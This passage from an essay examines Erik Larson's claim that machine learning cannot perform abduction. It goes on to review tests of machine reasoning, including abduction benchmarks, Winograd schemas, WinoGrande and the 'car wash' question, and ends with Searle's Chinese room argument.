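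The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that this formula can't be how anybody gets a new idea, because A already appears in the middle step. The woman has to think of the tanker before she can reason that it would explain the water. A later tradition, which goes back to Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper on "inference to the best explanation", is mainly about comparing explanations that somebody has already thought of. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, therefore divides abduction into *generation*, thinking of possible explanations, and *selection*, choosing the best of them. Much of the dispute with Larson depends on whether people mean generation or selection.

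### Larson's four steps

Larson's argument comes down to this:

1. Everyday thought and the use of language require abduction.
2. Machine learning is induction. (The older AI, which followed hand-written rules, was deduction.)
3. The three kinds of inference are distinct. None reduces to another, and no combination of two produces the third.
4. So more data and computing power will not make a machine-learning system understand.

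His examples from language make the need for abduction plausible. A translator who reads "the box is in the pen" has to work out that the pen is an enclosure, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Google Translate still chose the writing pen when Broad (2021) reviewed the book in *Ghosts in the machine*. Larson says that holding a conversation and going out to buy milk also require abduction. In these cases people guess at what is plausible "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities".

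Larson's grander examples are less helpful than they seem. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's review in The New Atlantis, recounts two of them. In the first, Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin investigates two savage murders and a voice nobody can identify, and guesses that the killer was an orangutan. But Poe chose the culprit before he wrote the clues, so the story is not evidence of how anyone finds a culprit. In the second, Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets after centuries of astronomy had put the Earth there. Larson says, in a passage quoted by Tech Monitor, that Copernicus did this by first "ignoring all the data or reconceptualising it". "Reconceptualising" is much closer to the truth, since Copernicus relied heavily on the older observations and changed how to interpret them.

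Larson's case against induction starts with Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that a farmer feeds at nine every morning. The turkey concludes that food always comes at nine, but on Christmas Eve the farmer cuts its throat. A hundred more breakfasts would only have made the turkey more confident. In a passage of the book on the website *Archive Index*, Larson writes that somebody could warn the turkey, but it would then have "prior knowledge, supplied by humans" and would no longer be relying on induction.

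Larson draws a general conclusion from this about learning systems. He told TechTalks that their inferences "have to be in the data", and that many of the inferences people routinely make are not. Felin and Holweg later argued something similar about language models in *Theory Is All You Need*. They hold that prediction from data is backward-looking, while a person can believe something that existing data count against and then run experiments to produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

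The turkey story is weaker evidence than Larson needs. The turkey goes wrong largely because its experience is narrow. With records from a thousand farms, it could have learned by induction alone that the feeding stops in late December. Induction might still fail in cases unlike anything in the records. Larson told Mind Matters that conversation is full of such cases, so a machine couldn't work out what to say next from a million earlier conversations. This prediction has held up poorly. Language models trained on far more human text than that now converse well enough to pass for people in short tests.

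Larson's claim that the kinds of inference don't combine is meant to rule out hybrid systems such as IBM's Watson, which joined hand-written rules to statistical learning and beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He argues that deduction and induction are "formally distinct" from abduction, so combining them can't produce it.

Larson traces researchers' neglect of abduction to Turing's shift in focus from insight to problem-solving. Turing's early distinction between insight and ingenuity resembles Peirce's distinction between having a hypothesis and testing it. The shift may explain why researchers neglected abduction, but it isn't a further reason to think that neglecting it was a mistake.

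### "Abduction in name only"

Larson writes that nobody knows how to program abduction and that "no one is working on it", as The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022) reports. The second claim is false if taken literally. A reader of the TechTalks article replied with the title of a 1994 book on computing abduction, and the computer science department at Larson's old university, the University of Texas at Austin, lists several papers on the subject from 2011 and 2012. Larson knew of such work but considered it "abduction in name only".

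One target was abductive logic programming, which researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The programmer writes down a set of rules T and a list of statements that the program may assume. Given an observation O, the program looks for a set of assumptions Δ that meets two conditions:

T and Δ together imply O
T and Δ together contain no contradiction

For the wet street, T might contain "if it rained, the road is wet", "if the tanker washed the road, the road is wet" and "if it rained, the pavement is wet". The program may assume rain or washing. Rain would imply a wet pavement, but the pavement was observed to be dry, so only washing is left. Larson objects that this is a variant of deduction. The program works backwards through its rules and cannot reach an explanation that the programmer left out.

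Bayesian networks replace the strict rules with probabilities. Such a network is a diagram of causes and effects, with numbers for how probable each effect is given its causes, and researchers can estimate these numbers from data. Larson calls this a variant of induction. To choose among explanations, the network uses Bayes's rule:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence, in this case the whole scene of wet road, dry pavement, clear sky and tanker. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks outside. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of such a scene if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the prior is 0.20 for rain and 0.02 for cleaning. The likelihood is 0.001 for rain, which would have wetted the pavement too, and 0.5 for cleaning. Then:

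rain: 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.0002
cleaning: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

Cleaning starts out a tenth as probable as rain and ends up 50 times as probable. The calculation seems to be the same inference the woman made.

Larson replies that the hard part was supplying the list of hypotheses, which somebody had to do before the calculation began. If the list included a burst water main instead of cleaning, with a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood of 0.01 (since the tanker would then be there by coincidence), the product would be 0.00001, and rain would come out 20 times as probable. The arithmetic would be correct, but the answer would be wrong because cleaning was not on the list. Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021) adds that data never determine a single explanation, so a machine can't simply read the right list off the data either.

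This is a fair criticism of the Bayesian networks of the time, but it applies just as much to Peirce's own formula, which, as Frankfurt noticed, also starts with the hypothesis already given. The programs did perform abduction if the term means selecting among hypotheses. Larson is right that they didn't if it means generating hypotheses, but then he needs to explain how people generate them.

The philosopher David Miller argues in *Machine Guessing I* that nobody can derive hypotheses from experience, and that knowledge grows by guessing blindly and then using reason to reject bad guesses. If so, generating hypotheses takes no special faculty, and a computer can guess blindly as well as anyone. Larson follows Peirce in thinking that human guesses are much better than blind ones. That seems right about the woman in the street, who did not go through thousands of absurd explanations before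 thinking of the tanker. But her guess was presumably good because she knew a lot about streets, rain and tankers, and she learned most of that from experience.

### Whether abduction is a separate kind of inference

Some people think that selecting a hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit with the evidence is already induction. Harvey Mudd College's *Probabilistic Abduction* defines abduction as finding the explanation with the highest probability given the evidence, and says that common machine-learning methods do this all the time, though no one calls it abduction. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does Abductive Reasoning really exist?* dismisses both induction and abduction as "pre-Bayesian gropings in the dark".

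A little algebra makes the claim more exact. The hypothesis with the highest value of P(e | h) × P(h) is also the one with the lowest value of

−log P(h) − log P(e | h)

Logarithms to base 2 give values in bits. For rain, the hypothesis term is 2.3 bits and the evidence term is 10.0, a total of 12.3. For cleaning, the terms are 5.6 and 1.0, a total of 6.6. If simpler hypotheses get higher priors, the first term measures the hypothesis's complexity and the second measures how badly it fits the evidence. The second term has the same form as the loss used to train a language model.

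In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way to do without a list of hypotheses. His method considers every computer program p whose output begins with the data x, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(p):

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Some program in this collection amounts to the tanker hypothesis, so nobody has to think of it. However, no computer can calculate the sum exactly, so nobody can run the method. A practical system has to find good hypotheses without trying them all, and Larson's problem returns as a search problem. An essay in Glass Bead objects to the whole tradition on other grounds, arguing that the old sceptical doubts about induction apply fully to any purely inductive model of the mind.

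Philosophers disagree about where induction ends and abduction begins. *Wiring the 'Why'* recounts that Harman regarded generalising from cases as a special case of inference to the best explanation, while others define induction so broadly that it includes abduction. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill influenced many to count every method of finding causes as inductive. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch places language models in this tradition, because the induction he attributes to them is a search for the circumstance that makes a difference. The wet street example fits this description well. The road and the pavement lie under the same sky, but only the road is wet, and one difference between them is that the tanker drove only over the road.

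So the boundary looks too unclear to support an argument that depends on nothing crossing it. A reviewer for the Independent Institute complains that Larson uses abduction as a catch-all for human intelligence. If the word covers whatever people can do and machines can't, then by definition machines can't do it. The reviewer would also change the book's subtitle to say that computers "don't" think as we do, rather than "can't", since Larson offers no proof of impossibility.

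### Reviewers who wanted a different argument

Hasselberger thinks that Larson concedes too much by treating understanding as a matter of inference at all. When a gust of wind lifts the papers on his desk, he sees at once that his coffee mug could serve as a paperweight, without thinking of the countless other facts he knows about mugs. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". To follow *Othello*, he argues, a reader must know what love, jealousy and betrayal are and why they matter, which people know from living their own lives.

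This might be right about understanding as grasp of meaning. It is weaker as a claim about ability, because language models now discuss Othello's jealousy competently even though they probably don't care about him. Hasselberger also observes in passing that abductive tasks, such as reading a situation correctly or interpreting an ambiguous sentence, have definite right outcomes, so one could imagine training an algorithm to reach them. That observation counts against Larson's argument.

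Broad objects that Larson hardly mentions biases in machine translation, though they would have helped his case. Google Translate turned "she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" because it picked the statistically more likely translation, as it did with "pen". Broad also asks why reasoning and language should be the measure of intelligence.

### What the training method leaves open

The main objection to Larson is that machine learning is induction during training, but his conclusion follows only if everything the trained system does is also induction. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of sums with their answers. Memorising these sums would not help with new ones, so a good way for the network to lower its loss is to learn to add. If it did, it would have learned deductive arithmetic by induction.

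The same could happen with abduction. A language model's training texts include detective stories, medical case reports and forum posts in which a mechanic reads a list of symptoms and names the fault. A passage might describe a wet road, a dry pavement and a clear sky, mention a tanker round the corner, and continue, "So it must have been the". A model that in some way takes account of the dry pavement will have a lower loss here than one that gives "rain" a high probability because rain and wet roads often go together.

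Larson's claim that kinds of inference can't be combined to produce another kind doesn't rule this out. All machine learning runs on computer chips, which carry out fixed logical operations that are, if anything, deductive. So machines already perform induction using parts that perform none, and he gives no reason why abduction couldn't arise the same way.

In an experiment that bears directly on this point, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (*Out-of-Context Abduction*, 2025) trained models on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of how each one behaves, but on no examples of the chatbots talking. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly inferred the name of at least one chatbot after seeing replies typical of it. To do this, it had to connect the replies with a description from its earlier training, which had never paired the two. The result is modest, since the model in effect had a short list of candidates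 to choose from, but the inference was not "in the data" in any simple sense.

This shows only that a system trained by induction *may* learn abduction. It may also learn a shortcut, as the skin-cancer classifier did when it relied on the surgeons' ink. Larson hoped to settle the question by reasoning about the nature of inference, but we have to test the systems to find out.

### Tests of machine abduction, 2019 to 2026

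Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published the best-known test in 2019. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the program has to choose which of two explanations better connects them. For example, someone leaves a window open, goes to work, and comes home to find the house in a mess. The best program then available chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing. When programs wrote their own explanations, human judges accepted about 45% of the best program's, compared with 96% of those written by people.

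*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 50 items from this test, along with 26 other sets of problems. On the choice between explanations, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93% when it wrote out its reasoning. With only 50 items, these scores are not clearly different from the 2019 human score. The items have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data.

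Detective puzzles are harder and closer to Larson's examples. In 2023 Maksym Del and Mark Fishel collected 191 short mysteries from a website where readers try to name the culprit. Readers were right 47% of the time on average, and GPT-4 38%. On a sample of 50 of these mysteries, the best model in *AbductionBench* scored 73%. Here too, some of the solutions may have been in that model's training data.

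The short items may not test much reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tried Jev, a commercial system that is not a language model and returns a choice with no text. It scored 87% on the 2019 items, more than some language models, but only 36% on the mysteries. Choosing between two one-line explanations may require little more than a sense of what usually happens, while a mystery requires weighing many clues.

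Producing an explanation remains much harder for the models than choosing one. On the 2019 stories, the systems averaged 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for producing. This result is the most favourable to Larson, because he cares about how explanations are produced. But the scores probably exaggerate the gap, because another language model marked each explanation against a single reference answer, and a sensible explanation that differed from it could count as wrong. If the reference answer for the wet street were a burst pipe, "the tanker washed it" would fail. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the marking but did not measure its accuracy systematically.

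They also tested whether models revise their conclusions, as the woman did when she noticed the dry pavement. The models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 trials, the model named the same group at every turn. It moved from a wrong first answer to a right last one in only 7 trials. No people took this test, so it's hard to say how much of this result reflects a failure to revise and how much reflects ignorance of hacking groups, which more evidence wouldn't fix. The eight models were mostly small or inexpensive, and the experimenters had switched off the models' built-in reasoning as far as they could for this task. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

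Training can improve how well models generate hypotheses, which counts against the claim that nobody has a clue how to program this ability. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) score sets of hypotheses without reference answers. Each hypothesis should explain the observations and make meaningful predictions about new cases, as the tanker hypothesis predicts water in the next street. The set should also be diverse. Models trained on these scores improved on all three criteria and did better on existing tests of abduction. The method only works where a computer can run the hypotheses as code, so the results are little evidence about streets or conversations. But they show that developers can make coming up with several good explanations a target for training, much as Hasselberger had imagined.

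Other findings are mixed. *Wiring the 'Why'* cites a 2023 study that found abduction the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, and a 2025 study that found models struggled with abduction but did well at deduction. Such results don't really contradict each other, because some researchers test abduction with a choice between two sentences and others with an open question. Together, the tests are strong evidence against the view that a system trained by prediction cannot select explanations. They also show that the models tested can generate explanations, but much less well.

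### Floridi's "abductive appearance"

High scores are compatible with the view that language models only imitate abduction. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that a model generates each token from learned probabilities, and that its output looks abductive because the training text is full of people's explanations. If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and settle on the battery. A mechanic might say the same after inferring what is wrong with the car, but in their view the model has only strung together probable sentences about car trouble.

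Some critics think it misguided to compare language models with abduction at all, since the models perform no inference. Floridi and colleagues reply that they claim only a systematic resemblance in the output. Other critics say the resemblance must be superficial without common sense or knowledge of causes. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have written down so many causes and effects that a model can often imitate causal reasoning from text alone. Critics also object that the output is frequently incoherent. Floridi and colleagues respond that this was truer of weaker models, and that the imitation gets more convincing as models improve.

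A more serious objection is that the models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model's training data may have included many similar problems, and that changing the format can make it fail where a person would adapt. This claim is testable and concerns the right sort of evidence. But combined with their answer about incoherence, it makes the theory hard to refute, because they can treat any failure as evidence that a model doesn't abduce and attribute any success to better imitation.

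Floridi and colleagues also consider whether their analysis applies to newer kinds of model. They limit their claim to systems that complete text token by token, and they point out that GPT-5.1 still does this, since its hidden reasoning also consists of tokens. That is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how the network arrives at the probabilities before a token is sampled. If it gives "tanker" a high probability because it has represented the fact that rain would have wetted the pavement, then something like inference took place before any sampling. The sample dialogues they discuss, two of which they wrote for the paper, can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers have to look inside the networks or vary the questions.

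Floridi and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that a language model on its own proposes explanations without testing them against the world, and tends to offer one even when "I don't know" would be the right answer. But in Peirce's later scheme, testing is done by deduction and induction, so a system that guesses well and never checks would be doing abduction and neglecting the rest of the inquiry. A contributor to *AI and abduction*, a thread on a mailing list about Peirce, similarly has no doubt that deep learning uses abduction, mostly of the trivial and error-prone sort that people also use. For this contributor, the problem is that the models cannot say which of their claims are guesses or test them. Developers can add a search engine or another means of checking. Floridi and colleagues say that needing such additions only proves their point, but people also have to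 check their guesses against the world, as the woman in the street does when she walks round the corner to find out whether she was right.

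## The common-sense questions critics relied on, and how machines came to answer them, 2011 to 2026

Larson's example of the box in the pen dates from 1960, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who worked on machine translation, published it. In his version, little John finds his lost toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel argued that no program he could imagine would interpret "pen" as a playpen rather than a writing pen, because it would need something like an encyclopedia of everything people know. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

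For sixty years, critics of AI went on using questions like these, which anyone could answer but machines kept getting wrong. In the 2010s researchers turned the questions into a scored test, and by the end of 2019 a program had reached 90%.

### Changing one word

The test grew out of an example in the 1972 doctoral thesis of the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

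Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so it can't show which group is meant. Readers seem to use what they know about councils and protests, for instance that officials who expect a riot have a reason to refuse a permit.

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed a test made of such pairs and called them Winograd schemas. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued for using them in place of Turing's test. They agreed with Turing that typed English was enough to show thinking, but they objected to testing it through conversation. To pass for a person, a machine has to lie about its height and its parents, and programs in the Loebner competition, a yearly contest based on Turing's game, relied on jokes and evasions. Judges might also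 disagree about the same transcript. A schema leaves no room for evasion, and a computer can mark the answers.

The pairs also guard against shortcuts. A program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. If it always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, it will be right for one sentence and wrong for its twin, so it will average 50%, the same as guessing. So will any other rule that ignores the changed word. Levesque and colleagues also ruled out pairs in which the changed word alone gives away the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. They thought well-made schemas would be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text wouldn't help much. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could produce the switch in the councilmen example.

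Mitchell and Larson both used the schemas, but for different purposes. In her 2019 book, Mitchell used them to measure current programs. The best one she knew of scored about 61%, and she quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's joke that a machine that can't tell what "it" refers to is unlikely to take over the world. Larson used them as a cut-down version of Turing's test, to show that understanding even a single sentence can require knowledge that statistics do not supply. He had more at stake because, as the Independent Institute's reviewer points out, he regards understanding language as more or less equivalent to human-level intelligence.

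### From guessing to 90%

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history by people who took part in it. Ernest Davis had written most of the schemas, at about three an hour, and Vid Kocijan built one of the programs that helped to beat them. The usual test set has 273 sentences. People generally score a little over 90% on schemas like these.

| Year | System | Score |
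|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Winner of the only competition | 58% (on 60 easier-to-write pronoun questions) |
| 2017 | A system by the same team, on the schemas | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on the WinoGrande questions | 90.1% |
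| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

BERT and RoBERTa are networks from Google and Facebook that learned by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The usual way to get an answer out of a language model is simple. The tester writes the sentence twice, once with each noun in place of the pronoun:

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the trophy is too large.
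The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the suitcase is too large.

The model gives each version a probability, and the more probable one counts as its answer. So the 2018 scores came almost entirely from pattern prediction, which the test's designers had thought wouldn't work. When Larson's book came out in 2021, the best systems were already scoring close to humans.

### Clues and copies

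Some of the schemas were easier than their writers had believed. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and "now I have to get it repaired". People repair roofs and rarely repair trees, so the word "repaired" is almost enough to show that "it" means the roof. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences like this among the 273.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for clues that people would miss. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on pronoun questions only fragments of the sentences, such as "because it is too large". A person couldn't answer from these fragments, but the model still chose correctly 65% of the time. They also proposed giving a point only when a system gets both twins right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. Together, the two scores imply that it gave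 the same answer to both twins in about a fifth of the pairs, despite the changed word.

That is a real weakness, but RoBERTa switched its answer correctly in the other four fifths. Dropping the 37 easy sentences made almost no difference to its score. The flaws in the test therefore explain only a small part of the rise from 2016.

Elazar and colleagues raised the stronger objection that the skill came mostly from training on tens of thousands of similar questions. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and a related model without that training by having them complete "because the trophy is too ..." with "large" or "small". When scored by pairs, the models did no better than chance. This objection is harder to apply to GPT-3, which scored 88.3% without training on similar questions, although its training text included some of the test questions.

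In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences resembling the test items. BERT answered 79% of the items correctly when its training text contained a similar sentence and 70% when it didn't. For RoBERTa the figures were 92% and 86%, though only 21 items had no match. Exact copies didn't seem to help, since "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" is as ambiguous in the training text as in the test. A sentence about somebody who couldn't lift a box because it was so heavy is more helpful, because it links being hard to lift with being heavy. This looks to me more like learning a fact about lifting from a book than like cheating, but it also means the test was never Google-proof.

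### WinoGrande

In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues tried to build a larger test without the clues. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions, gave each worker a random topic to vary the questions, and had three other people check each one. About 53,000 questions passed.

Then they used a program to filter the questions. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of them, discarded those, and used the trained network to represent each of the remaining 47,000 as a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these lists, to predict the right answers to the other questions. If more than about three quarters of the predictions for a question were right, something in its style was probably giving the answer away. The program removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions, trained new classifiers on the rest, and repeated this until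 it found fewer than 500 to remove.

One pair that the filter caught concerns a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". The other version has "dull". A program can match the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved and the unpleasant word with the thing he ignored, and it need know nothing about monkeys or toys. (One might reply that people do something similar.)

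The filter left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on them after training on the full collection, including the rejected questions, and 59.4% after training on about 800. People scored 94%. But by 2021 a larger network with more training had reached 91.3%. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with only a few examples to show it the format. A high score therefore no longer required training on a large set of these questions.

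Kocijan and colleagues complain that many of WinoGrande's sentences can still be solved by association and that others make little sense. One says that a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", which the sentence has already stated. They also found that more than half of the filtered questions had lost their twin, and with it the protection that made the original design clever.

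Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had created the test, conclude that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. The designers had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine would have to do the same. Kocijan and colleagues also doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately. They suggest longer tasks with free answers, or questioning a system interactively to see how deep its understanding goes. That is quite close to the oral examination Turing had in mind, and it brings back the difficulty of marking that the schemas were supposed to avoid.

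### Larson in 2026

In *After AI*, a 2026 newsletter post, Larson concedes that AI has made a "quantum jump" in what it can do, and that this happened in his own field, the processing of human language. He belongs to a class action against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, over its use of his 2021 book. He writes that Anthropic took in the book and then "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" it contained.

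If Larson's book was in the training text, a model might have learned his questions along with his discussion of them. Its answers to those questions are therefore weak evidence on their own. However, the scores on WinoGrande make memory an unlikely explanation for the whole change, and Larson himself doesn't try to explain the change that way.

He is disappointed by how it came about. Developers removed a constraint on how networks process a sentence, added enormous amounts of computing and text, and got machines that can talk. He says this has taught us nothing interesting about how people solve problems or where human intelligence comes from. He is still sure that our intelligence is unlike a frontier model's, and he says the models capture human language and regurgitate it appropriately.

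His second book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng, builds on that view. According to Penguin Random House's summary, current models rely on "statistical induction at scale" and have no grasp of meaning, consequence or purpose. In this account, intelligence comes from dealing with the world, guided by goals and feedback. Larson and Ng want developers to build systems that support human judgement rather than imitate people. The Book Company's trade listing, *Augmented Human Intelligence* (2026), gives the publication date as 27 October 2026, but Larson writes in his post that it "looks like now in January", so the book has probably slipped to January 2027.

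Larson has kept his diagnosis that the machines do induction, but he has given up much of what he had used it to predict. In 2021 he used it to explain why machines could not handle ordinary language. Now that they can, he uses it to support a claim about meaning and purpose, which is much harder to test. He may be right about meaning. But someone who accepted his argument in 2021 would have expected the machines to go on failing, and I think their success should lower our confidence in the argument, including the part about abduction.

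### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral that he wanted to get his car washed at a place 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). He needed to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

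felix089 then put the question to many more systems in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. On a first try, 11 of the 53 answered "drive", and only 5 did so in all of ten further tries. GPT-5 was right 7 times out of 10, while the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed. In Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another Opper AI poll, Claude Opus 4.7 voted "walk", but in its explanation it first praised the short distance, then noted the catch and concluded that you must drive. A language model writes its tokens in order, so if the vote came first, the reasoning could not change it.

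The surrounding instructions also affect the answer a great deal. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short instruction to structure its reasoning, and the model correctly answered "drive" in all 100 trials. With the same instruction inside the long prompts of a working product, it was right in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and none of 20 with another. The model was evidently able to answer the question, but whether it did depended on surrounding text that wouldn't affect a person much.

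One question proves little, and a right answer to it may prove even less. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might say "drive" because it has noticed that the car must be there, or just because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart they used the same device as Levesque and changed one fact. Somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday situations along these lines and calculated

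S = P(cautious choice when it is needed) − P(cautious choice when it isn't)

where the cautious choice in the example is driving. A model that always says "drive" gets 0, and one that always responds correctly to the change gets 1. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 0.88, about the same as the 0.87 of the human raters. The human figure is somewhat flattering, since Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which most raters agreed.

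They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using seven models whose probabilities anyone can read. The right answer is always to drive, because the car has to be there. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, but were shifted towards driving. The need for the car therefore made driving more likely, but did not override the effect of a short distance, as it should have. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance. Its preferences followed the same kind of curve, and it was right only because it had little tendency to choose walking at all, even to get coffee 10 metres away.

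*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) reports the lowest scores, from a test of 12 models. Each of its 1,145 questions is a request for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time, and eight of the models scored below 30%. These rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed and kept the versions it got wrong.

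The pattern of errors is more informative than the error rates. On 44% of the items, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway. Models could usually supply the relevant fact when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the distracting task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense but fail to use it, and that a suitable instruction fixes much of this. Li and colleagues are more doubtful about such fixes. One instruction raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, but apparently only by making the model more cautious, since it got no better at telling which questions had such a requirement.

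The latest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and developers have released stronger ones since. The car wash question is now useless for testing whether those newer models still fail, because thousands of people have discussed the answer online. New pairs of the kind Li and colleagues wrote would be a fairer test.

### Poor tests or a moving line

Defenders of AI complain that critics treat each test as decisive until a machine passes it, and then call it a bad test. The history of the schemas gives this complaint some support. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern claimed that doing better than guessing required working out what was going on. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it succeeded. Ten years later, machines had beaten the test, but Davis and Morgenstern were not convinced that the machines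 were intelligent.

But other critics had rejected the test from the start. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Hofstadter had worked with Mitchell on Copycat and shares much of her outlook. He raised his objection eight years before programs succeeded at the test, so he can't be accused of changing his standard in response. Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their choices. When researchers later tried this, models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation.

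I think Hofstadter was right about the test but mostly wrong about what would beat it. He expected special methods for solving pronoun puzzles. Some existed, but GPT-3 did nearly as well as the specialised systems with a general method that also let it translate and write essays. A method that works on nearly everything is hard to dismiss as a trick. Critics were entitled to treat failure on Bar-Hillel's example or the schemas as good evidence that a program lacks something, though passing was never good evidence that it has everything else.

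The remaining failures are also different. In 2016 a program could not reliably tell what "it" meant in a plain sentence not designed to mislead. To get similar failures in 2026, researchers often have to hide a requirement behind a distracting detail, and Wu and colleagues needed several rounds of rewriting. But the car wash question began as a plain sentence or two that someone posted on social media, and nearly every available model got it wrong.

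## Whether text alone can teach meaning: the dispute over language models, 2020 to 2023

Larson later complained that language models have no grasp of meaning, a complaint older than the models. Philosophers have argued since 1980 about whether a computer could understand language just by running the right program. In 2020 two computational linguists asked the narrower question of whether a system can learn what words mean from text alone. They answered no, starting a dispute that was still going when ChatGPT appeared.

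### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could also answer questions that required such inferences, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

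Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work by hand in a locked room. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English, which he uses to match symbols by their shapes and choose which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, or that he is passing back answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

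Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rules, scratch paper and stored symbols, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Even if his head held two systems, one for each language, Searle thought they would be nothing alike. The English one would link the word "hamburger" to hamburgers, while the Chinese one would only follow "squiggle squiggle" with "squoggle squoggle".

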